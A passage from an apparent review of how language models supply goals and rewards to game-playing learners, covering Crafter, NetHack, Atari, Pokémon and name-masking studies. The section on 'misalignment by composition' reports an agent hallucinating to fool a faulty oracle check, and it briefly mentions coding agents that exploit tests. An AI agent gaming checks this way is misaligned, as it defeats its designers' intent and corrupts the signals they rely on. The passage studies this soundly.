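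These mistakes did less damage than one might expect. In another test, Du and colleagues gave Codex a prompt with fewer examples and more general advice. Only 34.1 percent of its suggestions were sensible, and more than half of the rewards were for actions that went against common sense, yet the learner unlocked about as many achievements as before. A bad suggestion wastes some of the learner's time, but the learner can still earn rewards for following good ones.

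A missing suggestion can be worse. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone. A learner that relies on the suggestions has no reason to make one, and may never learn the skills that require it. This is close to having a prior of zero in Bayes' rule, because no amount of practice would raise the value of a goal that the language model never suggested.

It is also unclear how much of the guidance came from Codex. The main prompt contained a list of valid verbs and two worked examples with suggestions such as chopping a tree and drinking water. Those examples already included six of the ten sensible actions that earned the learner rewards. The later prompt described the game as similar to Minecraft and told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft. Neither prompt required the language model to work out the purpose of a wholly unfamiliar game.

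The captions are another source of error. Most of the experiments used perfect captions from the game's internal data, but Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on sentences written by people. With this captioner, a learner that chopped grass never got credit for it, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling. A learner that chopped a tree often got credit for chopping grass as well, since the two phrases share a word. In both cases a correct suggestion led to the wrong reward, though ELLM still did fairly well with these captions.

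### Guessing where household objects belong

Housekeep, a simulated household with a robot, tests more directly whether a system can infer what people want. The robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong without being told where that is. The benchmark's designers asked many people which places were suitable. How an object behaves in the simulator doesn't reveal their answers, so the names of the objects and furniture are the main evidence.

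Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects in each. They asked a version of GPT-3 whether each object belonged in each place, and rewarded the learner for following its answers. The model rejected between 87.6 and 94.0 percent of the unsuitable places. It accepted 85.7 and 87.5 percent of the suitable ones in the first two rooms, but only 50.0 and 66.7 percent in the other two.

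In three of the four rooms, ELLM put more objects in the right places during training without the true reward than the novelty methods did. Its lead was largest in the first two rooms, where the language model had accepted most of the suitable places. This suggests that the learner's success depended on the quality of the language prior, though four rooms are too few to establish this firmly.

Some of the model's mistakes are debatable. For example, it recommended putting a vase on the living-room table, which the benchmark counted as wrong. It is hard to call this a failure of the language prior, because households differ and the benchmark records what a particular group of people agreed on. A robot tidying one person's home would need evidence about that person, which no general prior can replace.

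### Newer systems with suggested goals

Later systems make the suggestions useful over longer periods. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) combines them with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The agent practises in imagined sequences of events, where it earns rewards for reaching goals that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 has suggested. The reward for a goal shrinks as the goal becomes familiar. In Crafter, this agent did 21.1 percent better than the strongest alternative, which used no language model. However, the prompts also described how the game works, so GPT was partly turning given rules into suitable goals.

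In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, in a faster version of Crafter. The standard score is an average across all 22 achievements that gives extra weight to rare ones. After 5 million steps, ELLM scored 28.4 percent and PPO without a language model scored 24.8 percent. The 3.6-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across PPO runs, which was 5.7 points.

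This lead is much less impressive than the one Du and colleagues found, perhaps because PPO could learn from the game's own rewards for achievements. A language model helps less when the game already rewards the right goals. Qi and colleagues also asked for new suggestions only every 200 steps to save time and money, which may have made the suggestions less relevant.

In the researchers' own system, a language model writes a program that chooses goals and ranks them by importance, and another model lists the actions relevant to each goal. The learner avoids other actions for part of its training. This system scored 33.8 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for human experts. When the researchers enforced the restrictions throughout training, the learner did well at first, but after 10 million steps it scored only 38.5 percent, compared with 43.9 percent under looser restrictions. This suggests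 that it can be worth following a language prior early on and overruling it once the learner has more experience.

The prompt for this system included the purpose of Crafter, which is to unlock achievements, and a request for a program that plans how to make tools. The language model therefore did little to identify the overall goal, but it supplied steps towards it, such as getting an iron pickaxe before looking for diamonds.

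### Rewards that a language model judges

*Motif* goes further than ELLM by having a language model judge events that the model did not suggest. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied Motif to NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. To win, the player must retrieve the Amulet of Yendor from deep in the dungeon, but learning agents rarely get far enough for this to matter. NetHack shows short messages about events, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and Motif uses these as captions.

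The method has three steps. First, Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared 500,000 pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The messages came from games by agents that were learning to increase their score. The researchers then trained a small reward model to predict Llama's choices, using the same formula as Nait El Barj and Sautory did in the cheese maze. Finally, a new agent learned to play with PPO, and earned this reward for each message m:

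r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r(m) is the reward model's output and N(m) is how often the message has appeared in the current episode, so repeating an event soon earns little reward. The researchers set ε at the median to discard the lower half of the rewards, where Llama's choices were less reliable. The agent could learn from this reward alone or from a weighted sum of it and the game's reward.

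The agent that learned only from Llama's judgments scored higher than an agent that learned from the score itself, and an agent that learned from both scored highest. In a control, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value, and the agent was not competitive, so counting messages cannot explain the gain.

The agents' behaviour suggests why. The agent trained on the score hurried down the stairs for the points and gold that a new level brought, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent killed more monsters near the start, gained experience and survived longer. Llama also favoured events that tend to lead to something good later, such as opening a door, so the agent did not have to discover the value of doors by itself. In this case the language prior mainly made the goal easier to learn, since the score already rewarded much of the same behaviour.

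### What the judge knew about NetHack

The usual prompt told Llama to favour play that raised the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Because that sentence states most of the goal, Klissarov and colleagues tried a prompt without it, which named NetHack and asked Llama to recall the game's goal before judging. The agent still performed well, but it scored significantly higher when the sentence was included.

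This is better evidence that a language model can supply a goal, but it is not evidence that Llama inferred the goal from the messages. Llama correctly described the Amulet of Yendor and the rules when asked about NetHack, whereas FLAN-T5, another language model, called NetHack a first-person shooter. Motif may have benefited from what Llama had already learned about NetHack, just as the models playing Zork I may have benefited from what they had learned about that game. Motif might not work as well for a game that people have written little about.

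Other results look more like the product of general expectations about what people want. NetHack players start with a pet and earn points for killing it. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 percent of games, while the agent trained on Llama's judgments did so in 33.4 percent, though this figure varied widely between runs. The prompt did not mention pets. But when the researchers told Llama to favour combat, it ranked messages about attacking the dog higher, so an explicit instruction could override this expectation.

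The prior also misled the agent in one version of the experiment. Llama favoured finding weapons and armour, which are useful in NetHack, but its preferences did not account for this agent having no actions for using them. When the researchers removed the penalty for repeated messages, the agent got stuck in loops, seeking out objects it could not use.

### Judging events while the agent learns

Motif is limited by its need for messages from earlier games. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from agents that had trained on the score for a billion steps, so even the agent that never received the score benefited from it indirectly. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with ONI, a system that sends messages to a language model and updates the reward while the agent is learning.

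The language model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 810,000 messages during 2 billion steps of play. The best version of ONI used the model only to label messages as helpful or not, and trained a classifier on those labels. It matched Motif on the score and on two tasks that required finding deeper staircases, but not on a task that required finding a character called the oracle. When the agents learned without reward from the game, ONI did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress.

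Zheng and colleagues also tested how much understanding of language these tasks require. They built a simpler version of ELLM that compares messages with a written goal by averaging the word vectors in each, which discards word order. It came close to Motif and ONI on the ordinary tasks, so recognising a few relevant words was almost enough.

The difference appeared when the researchers wrote two opposite goals, one to collect gold but not kill monsters and the other to kill monsters but not collect gold. The simpler system produced nearly identical behaviour for both, because the goals contain much the same words. ONI's agents concentrated on gold for the first goal and combat for the second. A high score in NetHack therefore does not show that a system has understood what its designer wants, and an easy way to test this is to give it opposite goals with similar wording.

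### Misalignment by composition

The oracle task shows how a reward based on reasonable judgments can contribute to senseless behaviour. An agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon, and nothing otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone made no progress because it never got far enough to earn it. An agent that also received Motif's reward succeeded in about 30 percent of games.

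Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent approached a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until the monster looked like the oracle. The agent then received its reward because the program that checked for success used only the monster's appearance.

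The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour together. Motif's reward alone produced careful and fairly ordinary play, and the oracle reward alone did not lead the agent to exploit the faulty check. When the two were combined, Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the oracle reward rewarded it for using those skills to exploit the check.

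This description makes the oracle reward sound slightly better than it was. Its check was wrong from the start, and the agent that used only this reward behaved harmlessly only because it could not exploit the mistake. In the terms used here, the result is reward hacking that required more skill than an agent could learn from the oracle reward alone. The practical danger remains, because a designer who tested the two rewards separately would have found nothing wrong with either. Unlike some coding agents that exploit tests, the agent that hacked the reward gave no sign of knowing what the designers wanted.

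A small change to Llama's prompt changed the agent's behaviour. The new prompt asked for much the same comparison but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama to comment on uncertainty. An agent trained with those judgments went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Scores in ordinary play did not differ significantly between the two prompts, so testing them there would not have revealed which one led to the trick.

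Klissarov and colleagues also corrected the check so that finding the oracle did not count during a hallucination. The agent with both rewards could still complete this version, though less often. Zheng and colleagues kept the original task in their comparison as a difficult problem with a rare reward, but acknowledged that agents could hack it. Motif's higher success rate on the original task may not mean that it was better at finding the oracle, because agents could also succeed by hallucinating.

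Llama could do little to prevent the trick. Its prompt did not mention the oracle, and it compared pairs of messages from games that other agents had played earlier. It might well have rejected a hallucinated oracle if Motif had given it the whole episode and the task, but the agent's reward depended on isolated messages, many of which described real progress.

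## Language models playing Atari games and Pokémon

The language model in Motif judged messages from NetHack but never played the game. A vision-language model can play a game by receiving the screen as an image and choosing which buttons to press. It then has to work out the goal from the image and achieve it. Tests on Atari games show that a model can be much better at working out the goal than at achieving it. Pokémon shows what can happen when a model remembers a slightly different game from the one it is playing.

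### GPT-4o on seven Atari games

Atari's early console games are a standard test for pixel-based learners. *Exploration with Foundation Models* covers seven that are hard to learn by trial and error because rewards are rare. At each step, GPT-4o received four recent screen images, spaced out to show movement, and a list of possible actions. It was asked which action it would take "to beat the game". The prompt left out the game's name, its goal and any record of earlier moves.

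The table compares GPT-4o with people and with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that learns from pixels. GPT-4o had no training on the games beyond whatever its pretraining contained.

| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
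| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 125 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 1,137 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o beat a Rainbow agent trained for 250,000 steps in Freeway and nearly matched it in Solaris. In Gravitar, it beat a Rainbow agent trained for 2.5 million steps. Its play suggests that it understood what was on the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it recognised the chicken and moved it up the screen. In Gravitar, it identified its own ship and an enemy and fired, which earned 250 points at once, half its total.

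In these games, a sensible first idea is nearly enough. An agent that only held the joystick up would also score in Freeway, but the comparison doesn't include one. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so one or two lucky shots could account for much of the lead in Gravitar.

In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified fetching the key as the next step but scored 0. Rainbow, which had no knowledge of what a key is for, also scored 0 after 250,000 steps, so the score does not distinguish an agent that has identified the next step from one that has not. In Pitfall, GPT-4o mistimed its jumps and scored −158, while Rainbow scored −7. Pitfall deducts points for accidents, so an agent can stay near zero by hardly going anywhere, and Rainbow's higher score does not necessarily mean it played better.

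The researchers call this pattern a "knowing–doing gap". Their evidence that GPT-4o knew what to do comes from selected moments of play, and they did not count how often it named the right goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, fetching the key is also only a step towards the goal. GPT-4o also failed for reasons other than execution. In Venture, it did not recognise the small pink square as the player's character, and knowing what people do in such games is little use to an agent that cannot find its character on the screen.

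In another experiment, GPT-4o occasionally took control of a PPO learner while it trained on Freeway. Over 100,000 steps, this learner improved faster than PPO alone or PPO with a novelty bonus. The researchers present the result as a best case because they chose Freeway knowing that GPT-4o had the right strategy and that the controls were easy. The result still shows that correctly identifying the goal can save a learner time when the remaining skill is simple.

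### Games with the objective supplied

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths et al., 2025) tested vision-language models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them kept secret. The models received raw screen images and could keep notes and restart after losing. The prompt described each game's objective and controls, so the benchmark mostly measures execution.

The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48 percent of the benchmark. That figure comes from a single checkpoint, 4.8 percent of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, averaged with zeros in the other nine games. A zero means only that a model did not reach the first checkpoint, but the researchers reviewed the runs manually and found that no model got past the very beginning of any game.

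Slow responses were part of the problem, since the games kept running while the models reasoned. When Zhang and colleagues paused three of the games between moves, the best score was still only 1.6 percent, from the same checkpoint in Kirby.

In The Legend of Zelda, all the models located the door out of the first room at the bottom of the screen, but they kept pressing "down" even when the character was not in line with it. In a simple practice game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked on all ten targets, but it completed only one of ten tasks that required dragging a marker along a path. One of the researchers completed every practice game through the same interface, so the interface does not explain the failures.

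Models also lost goals they had already identified. In Pokémon Crystal, GPT-4o lost track of its task of delivering a package. Adopting a goal in a long game includes retaining it, which depends on the notes as well as the model.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later measurement. It tested models on 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, with each task stated in the prompt, for example "Activate the switch using a bomb". Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 49.3 percent. The models were fairly good with menus but often failed to walk up to a person or object and interact with it. These scores are not comparable with those from VideoGameBench, because completing a short task is much easier than finishing a game.

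They also understate what the strongest models can do, since Ashok and colleagues tested smaller, cheaper ones. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat FireRed with a vision-only harness. These two runs had already contradicted Ashok and colleagues' conclusion that even frontier models cannot play through games like Pokémon without specially built aids. The knowing–doing gap of 2025 has clearly narrowed, at least in a famous game.

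### An item from the wrong version

In the Pokémon games, the player catches and trains creatures, defeats eight gym leaders in different towns and then battles the Elite Four. Red and Blue are two versions of the first game. FireRed and LeafGreen are remakes that keep most of the story but change some details.

*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue, which the independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming in March 2025. The prompt named the game and told the model to beat it. The harness converted information from the game's memory into text because Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before.

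In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in Blue. While playing Blue, Gemini wrongly concluded several times that it needed the Tea, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over. Comanici and colleagues do not give an exact duration or explain how Gemini abandoned the idea, but it must have got past the guard, because it finished the game after 813 hours.

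Gemini had the right overall goal throughout and was right that the guard wanted something. It got one step wrong because it relied on a detailed memory of the remake instead of guessing, as anybody could, that a thirsty person wants a drink.

Such a mistake can last a long time because failing to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the guard wants Tea rather than any drink. If the Tea exists, a search of one building has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and if there is no Tea, the search will certainly fail. Each failed search multiplies the odds by only 0.8, so after ten the odds are about even (9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Offering the guard a lemonade would settle the question at once, but an agent that is sure about the Tea has little reason to try it.

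The harness probably made things worse because it kept Gemini's goals and summaries of past play in the prompt, so a false belief could come back at every step as if it were fact. Comanici and colleagues call this "context poisoning". A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to catch errors, but it sometimes contributed to these fixations.

For a second run, the developer told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Gemini avoided several of its earlier mistakes and finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the instruction, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini and a finished harness, which the developer was still building during the first run. Comanici and colleagues think the instruction may also have hurt Gemini in a few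 critical places by discouraging it from using correct knowledge.

### What the same knowledge supplied

When Ashok and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the same obstacle in Pokémon Red, it correctly answered that the player can buy Fresh Water from a vending machine on the roof of a department store and give it to the guards. A newcomer would have to discover this by exploring, so a model that remembers it saves a lot of time. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 had already completed Red in 2025, in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The step counts don't show how much of the improvement came from better memory and how much from better play.

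Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished FireRed, where the player does need to give the guard Tea. The memory that misled Gemini would have helped them.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze tested how far such memories guide play. Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of FireRed using only screenshots and its own notes. In the prompt, qingze described it as "a Pokemon game", without giving the title or the aim, and told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge of such games. Fable 5 won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

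At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city and deliver it to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219, when a shop clerk handed it over. Nobody had told the model its goal, but it had little need to infer one from the screen because it already knew the plot. It recalled the plot despite an instruction to ignore such knowledge, but it waited for the screen to confirm each event.

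In the same setup, Fable 5 failed to cross the first route of Pokémon Crystal in 763 turns, which included three starts from the beginning. qingze concludes that the model plays well only where its memory is detailed, and that its memory of Crystal is coarser. But one run of each game is too little evidence to show that memory made the difference, and the failure was in execution. Fable 5 identified the right town to go to and worked out that the ledges in its way were one-way, but could not find a path around them. The models that Ashok and colleagues questioned also recalled the steps of Crystal's story almost perfectly, though a model could do that without remembering the layout of a route.

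### Knowing the genre and remembering the game

These cases involve two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of a genre suggests what a game of that kind is likely to require. In a role-playing game, for example, a person who blocks the road usually wants a favour, and a player who loses a fight should train or change the team. Memory of a particular game supplies facts such as who wants the Tea. This memory is more useful than genre knowledge when it is right but, like the remembered solutions to Zork I, it does not help in a new game.

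After losing to a gym leader who uses Water-type Pokémon, Gemini spent over 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which do well against that type. The same strategy works across the series. In another episode, a quirk of the harness trapped the player's character on a road where none of the usual ways out worked. After four hours, Gemini tried Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. Comanici and colleagues point out that this trap cannot occur in the ordinary game, so Gemini could not have remembered a solution, but knowing what Fly does was enough to find one.

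Ashok and colleagues provide the best test of the difference. They used two fan-made games, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, which belong to the same genre as the official games but have new regions and little documentation. Models that could recall nearly all the steps needed to progress in Red and Crystal got fewer than 30 percent right in Brown and Prism.

The researchers then had the same agent, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play both kinds of game. On the first frame of Red, it planned to trigger a meeting with Professor Oak by walking out of town. Within 100 rounds it had chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city. It later got stuck because it forgot that it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another. In Brown, the professor is in the next town to the south. The agent visited the houses in the first town and talked to the people there, but it never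 left, so it never got a Pokémon. The results for Crystal and Prism were similar.

Genre knowledge may even have worked against the agent in Brown. In Red, the player gets a first Pokémon in the home town, so someone who knows the series could reasonably search there. But the agent may also have been bad at exploring. The Atari researchers also tested GPT-4 on an empty grid of 25 squares. It almost always reached a reward when it knew the location, but when it had to search, it succeeded in only 70 to 84 percent of attempts, depending on the prompt. An agent that sometimes misses a reward in 25 squares could easily fail to leave a town, whatever it expects to find there.

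OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat a randomised daily challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The model cannot have memorised the game, which was released after its training data ends, but it could draw on the original Slay the Spire, which is well documented. The demonstration is also a single success that somebody chose to share. Slay the Spire 2 requires less exploration than Pokémon Brown, because its cards have their effects printed on them, whereas nothing on the screen in Brown's first town shows that the professor lives in the next one.

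## Games and worlds with the object names changed

Pokémon Brown gave language models a new map but kept the familiar names and rules of the series. Researchers can instead keep an environment's rules and change the names of its objects. If a model then does worse, either the old names were helping it or the new ones are hindering it.

Dubey and colleagues found that people took longer to finish a game with misleading pictures than one with meaningless blocks. In contrast, a reinforcement learner that knew no English played text adventures about as well when codes replaced the words. A language model has expectations about names, as people do, so masking and reversing the names should both affect it.

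Most experiments of this kind tell the model the goal. They measure whether it can follow rules and plan without familiar names, which is only indirect evidence about whether it could infer the goal from the environment.

### A language model that writes the rules

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pinductor, a system in which a language model writes a program that simulates the environment. The paper tests it mainly on MiniGrid tasks where the agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch of squares in front of it.

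The language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, receives ten recorded episodes, a code template and a task description that includes the goal. It writes four functions that specify how an episode starts, how each action changes the world, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. The reward function is the program's version of the goal.

Pinductor tests a program by running several simulated copies of the world through the recorded actions. Each copy predicts what the agent should see next and receives a weight based on how close the prediction is:

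w ∝ exp( −d(o′, o) / κ )

Here o′ is the predicted view, o is the recorded view, d measures the difference between them and κ sets how much difference the system tolerates. Copies that predict well have more influence on the next step. The program's score adds up how probable it makes the recorded views, averaged over N recordings:

L = (1/N) · Σ_recordings Σ_t E[ log P(o_t+1 | s_t+1, a_t) ]

P is the probability of the recorded view given the simulated state s and the action a, and E averages over the weighted copies. The language model receives the score and a list of the worst errors, then revises its program. A separate planner then uses one of the best programs to choose actions, and the language model keeps revising after each new episode. In the MiniGrid tasks, the score covers only what the agent sees, so mistakes in the reward function reach the language model only through the list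 of errors.

In one task, the agent has to cross a column of lava through a gap. Pinductor succeeded in 83 percent of its episodes. DreamerV3, which learns a world model without language, succeeded in none after training for 1,000 episodes, and in 39 percent when it also received the recordings. But DreamerV3 had no description of the task, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the language prior from the effect of the information in the prompt.

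### Removing the names and the description

Six and colleagues tested the effect of names by replacing environment and object names with less informative labels. Pinductor's average reward fell across the environments, so it had been using the names as well as fitting the recordings. The recordings included the reward after each step, so a model could in principle learn what the task rewarded without a name for it.

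Changing the names hurt the performance of the comparison system, POMDP Coder, less, and in some environments its performance improved. POMDP Coder also uses a language model to write a simulation, but it receives the true state of the world after each episode, including what the agent could not see. Six and colleagues suggest that this information made up for the missing names, and that some of the original names may have been misleading. They ran each condition only ten times, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

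Even with the new labels, the language model mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 Pinductor runs and 35 of 50 POMDP Coder runs. This suggests that it recognised a well-known benchmark, though the researchers caution that a mention does not show that the model relied on its memory. The ordinary code template contains class names such as "MinigridState". If the researchers left those in place, the model may only have been repeating the prompt in some of these runs.

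Recognition is less of a problem in Block, a version of Blocksworld that the researchers wrote themselves. A gripper moves along a row of stacks and rearranges the blocks, but the agent sees only the stack at its current position. Giving the classes generic names had no detectable effect. The model wrote an exactly correct program in 55 percent of 20 attempts with generic names and 36 percent of 50 attempts with the original names. When a neutral sentence replaced the task description, only one of ten attempts was correct, and most of the programs did not run.

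The description also mattered in MiniGrid. The table gives Pinductor's average reward with the full description and with none.

| Task | Full description | No description |
|---|---|---|
| Corners: reach a goal in one of the corners | 0.582 | 0.384 |
| Four rooms: reach a goal in another room | 0.433 | 0.130 |
| Unlock: use a key to open a door | 0.357 | 0.243 |
| Lava: cross to the goal through a gap | 0.594 | 0.000 |

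These losses do not isolate the effect of withholding the goal from Pinductor, because the description also covers the size and layout of the grid. A program that places the lava wrongly can fail even if its reward function is correct. The figures without a description also come from only three runs per task.

Six and colleagues say Pinductor is "stripped of every semantic cue" when it is given no description, which seems too strong. The code template, which they treat as separate from the description, lists the object types by name, including "goal", "key" and "lava". If the template stayed the same, the model could still find a square labelled "goal" in the recordings.

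### What actions reveal without rewards

In a further test with fewer cues, Qwen received only actions and the observations that followed them, with no task description, object names or rewards. The researchers asked it to describe the states, actions and objects of each environment.

The model identified the key and the door in most runs of Unlock, because the recordings show one object that the agent can carry and another that changes when the agent acts on it. It never identified lava as a hazard. In Corners, it usually confused the agent with the goal. It also failed to recognise MineSweeper, and one of its guesses was a card-matching game.

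An object's effects can therefore reveal its use, but often not whether anybody wants the result. In MiniGrid, both the goal and the lava end the episode when the agent enters them, and the reward distinguishes success from failure. Without the rewards or the endings, the model had little evidence to tell them apart. The name "lava" would have supplied the missing information. The researchers judged these answers by reading them and did not ask directly what the designer wanted, but this part of the study comes closest to testing identification.

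In Block, the choice between two explanations depended on the prior. The gripper never pushed against the end of the row in the 780 recorded steps, so the recordings were equally consistent with the end blocking the gripper and with the gripper reappearing at the other end. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, as it was for the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun.

After the language model was given the recordings, its program correctly had the end block the gripper in eight of the ten runs. Six and colleagues rightly do not count this as learning from the data, since the rule may have come from the language model's prior that walls block things. Episodes earned nothing when the program had this rule wrong. Those with an exactly correct program earned 0.257 on average, about as much as the same planner earned with the true rules.

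Practice did not reliably correct the mistake. The two runs that started with the wrong rule kept it throughout. Revision introduced it in three others, and only one of those recovered. Practice could expose the mistake only if the gripper pushed against the end of the row.

In the lava task, by contrast, a wrong rule did little harm. Half of the final programs treated lava as a wall, although in the real environment the agent can enter it, which ends the episode. These programs still earned 0.457 on average, compared with 0.514 for the correct ones, because the best plan under either rule is to go round the lava. A language prior can therefore lead to the intended behaviour even when the rule behind that behaviour is wrong.

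### Disguised plans and disguised tic-tac-toe

The best-known masking test for language models is Mystery Blocksworld, which researchers at Arizona State University introduced in the early 2020s. In ordinary Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of actions that rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The mystery version keeps the rules and still includes the goal in the prompt, but changes the words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack", for example. Early language models solved some of the ordinary problems but almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones.

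Some newer models play simple games almost as well when the games are disguised. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested models from OpenAI and Google and several open models on tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game in which players take objects from piles. They rewrote both games without changing the available choices or the outcomes, and always told the models the rules and how to win.

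One version of tic-tac-toe uses the numbers from 6 to 14. Two players take turns claiming a number, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The numbers can fill a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30, which makes this the same game as tic-tac-toe. In another version, each player tries to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and neither can use a jump length that has already been used.

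Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how many of the model's moves were among the best available, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also checked how often summaries of the model's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe. The table gives the results for the three smaller models in the version with numbers adding up to 30.

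| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, number game | Summaries naming tic-tac-toe, number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game least often but played best, so good play did not seem to depend on recognising tic-tac-toe. The two models that named it more often did worse than in the ordinary game. The researchers note that these percentages are minimum estimates, because a model can recognise a game without saying so. Even so, one would not expect this pattern if errors came mainly from poorly remembered tic-tac-toe strategies.

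Larger models did not play worse in the disguised game either. GPT-5 mini chose a best move 97.1 percent of the time, up from 92.2 percent in the ordinary game, and Qwen 3.5 improved from 94.9 to 98.6 percent. But models wrote more text per move as the disguises became more complicated. They may have kept up their performance by doing more work to translate the rules into something they could use, which is easier in a game with nine moves than in a long adventure.

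Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 both played worse in the river story. No disguise hurt every model, so a result from one model and one set of replacement words is weak evidence that language models need familiar names. None of these results shows that a model could infer the aim of tic-tac-toe from a board, because the prompt always stated how to win.

### Ordinary words in the wrong place

Researchers can replace the names in a game with meaningless labels or with real words that mean something else. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared both kinds of renaming across 35 games, including versions of chess, checkers and Pac-Man. The games came from public collections, with rules written in a formal language that allows almost any names for pieces, places and actions. A program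 can therefore rename all of these and still calculate the correct outcome of each move.

The models received the full rules and a sequence of five moves, and had to list every fact that would be true afterwards. They did not have to choose good moves or pursue a goal. The table shows how often the whole answer was correct under four naming schemes.

| Names in the rules | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
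|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 13.3% | 38.9% | 59.1% | 73.4% |
| Random strings of letters and digits | 5.9% | 7.9% | 41.1% | 64.3% |
| Numbered placeholders, such as "term1" | 1.0% | 8.3% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| Dictionary words, such as "chair" | 0.1% | 1.4% | 31.3% | 52.3% |

All four models did best with the original names and worst with unrelated dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that such words confuse a model when their ordinary meanings conflict with the rules. They also suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with placeholders than with random strings because placeholders such as "term41" and "term47" are easier to mix up.

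This broadly matches the pattern in people, but the replacement words were neutral nouns unrelated to the game. A rule that a "chair" captures a "forest" is odd, but it does not suggest a particular wrong move. A true reversal would swap the names of two pieces, so that following their usual meanings would lead to a specific mistake.

The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Świechowski and colleagues gave partial credit by dividing the number of facts in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number in either. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.898 with random strings, 0.865 with the original names, 0.852 with dictionary words and 0.822 with placeholders. The model gave perfect answers more often with familiar names, but its answers were not closer to correct on average.

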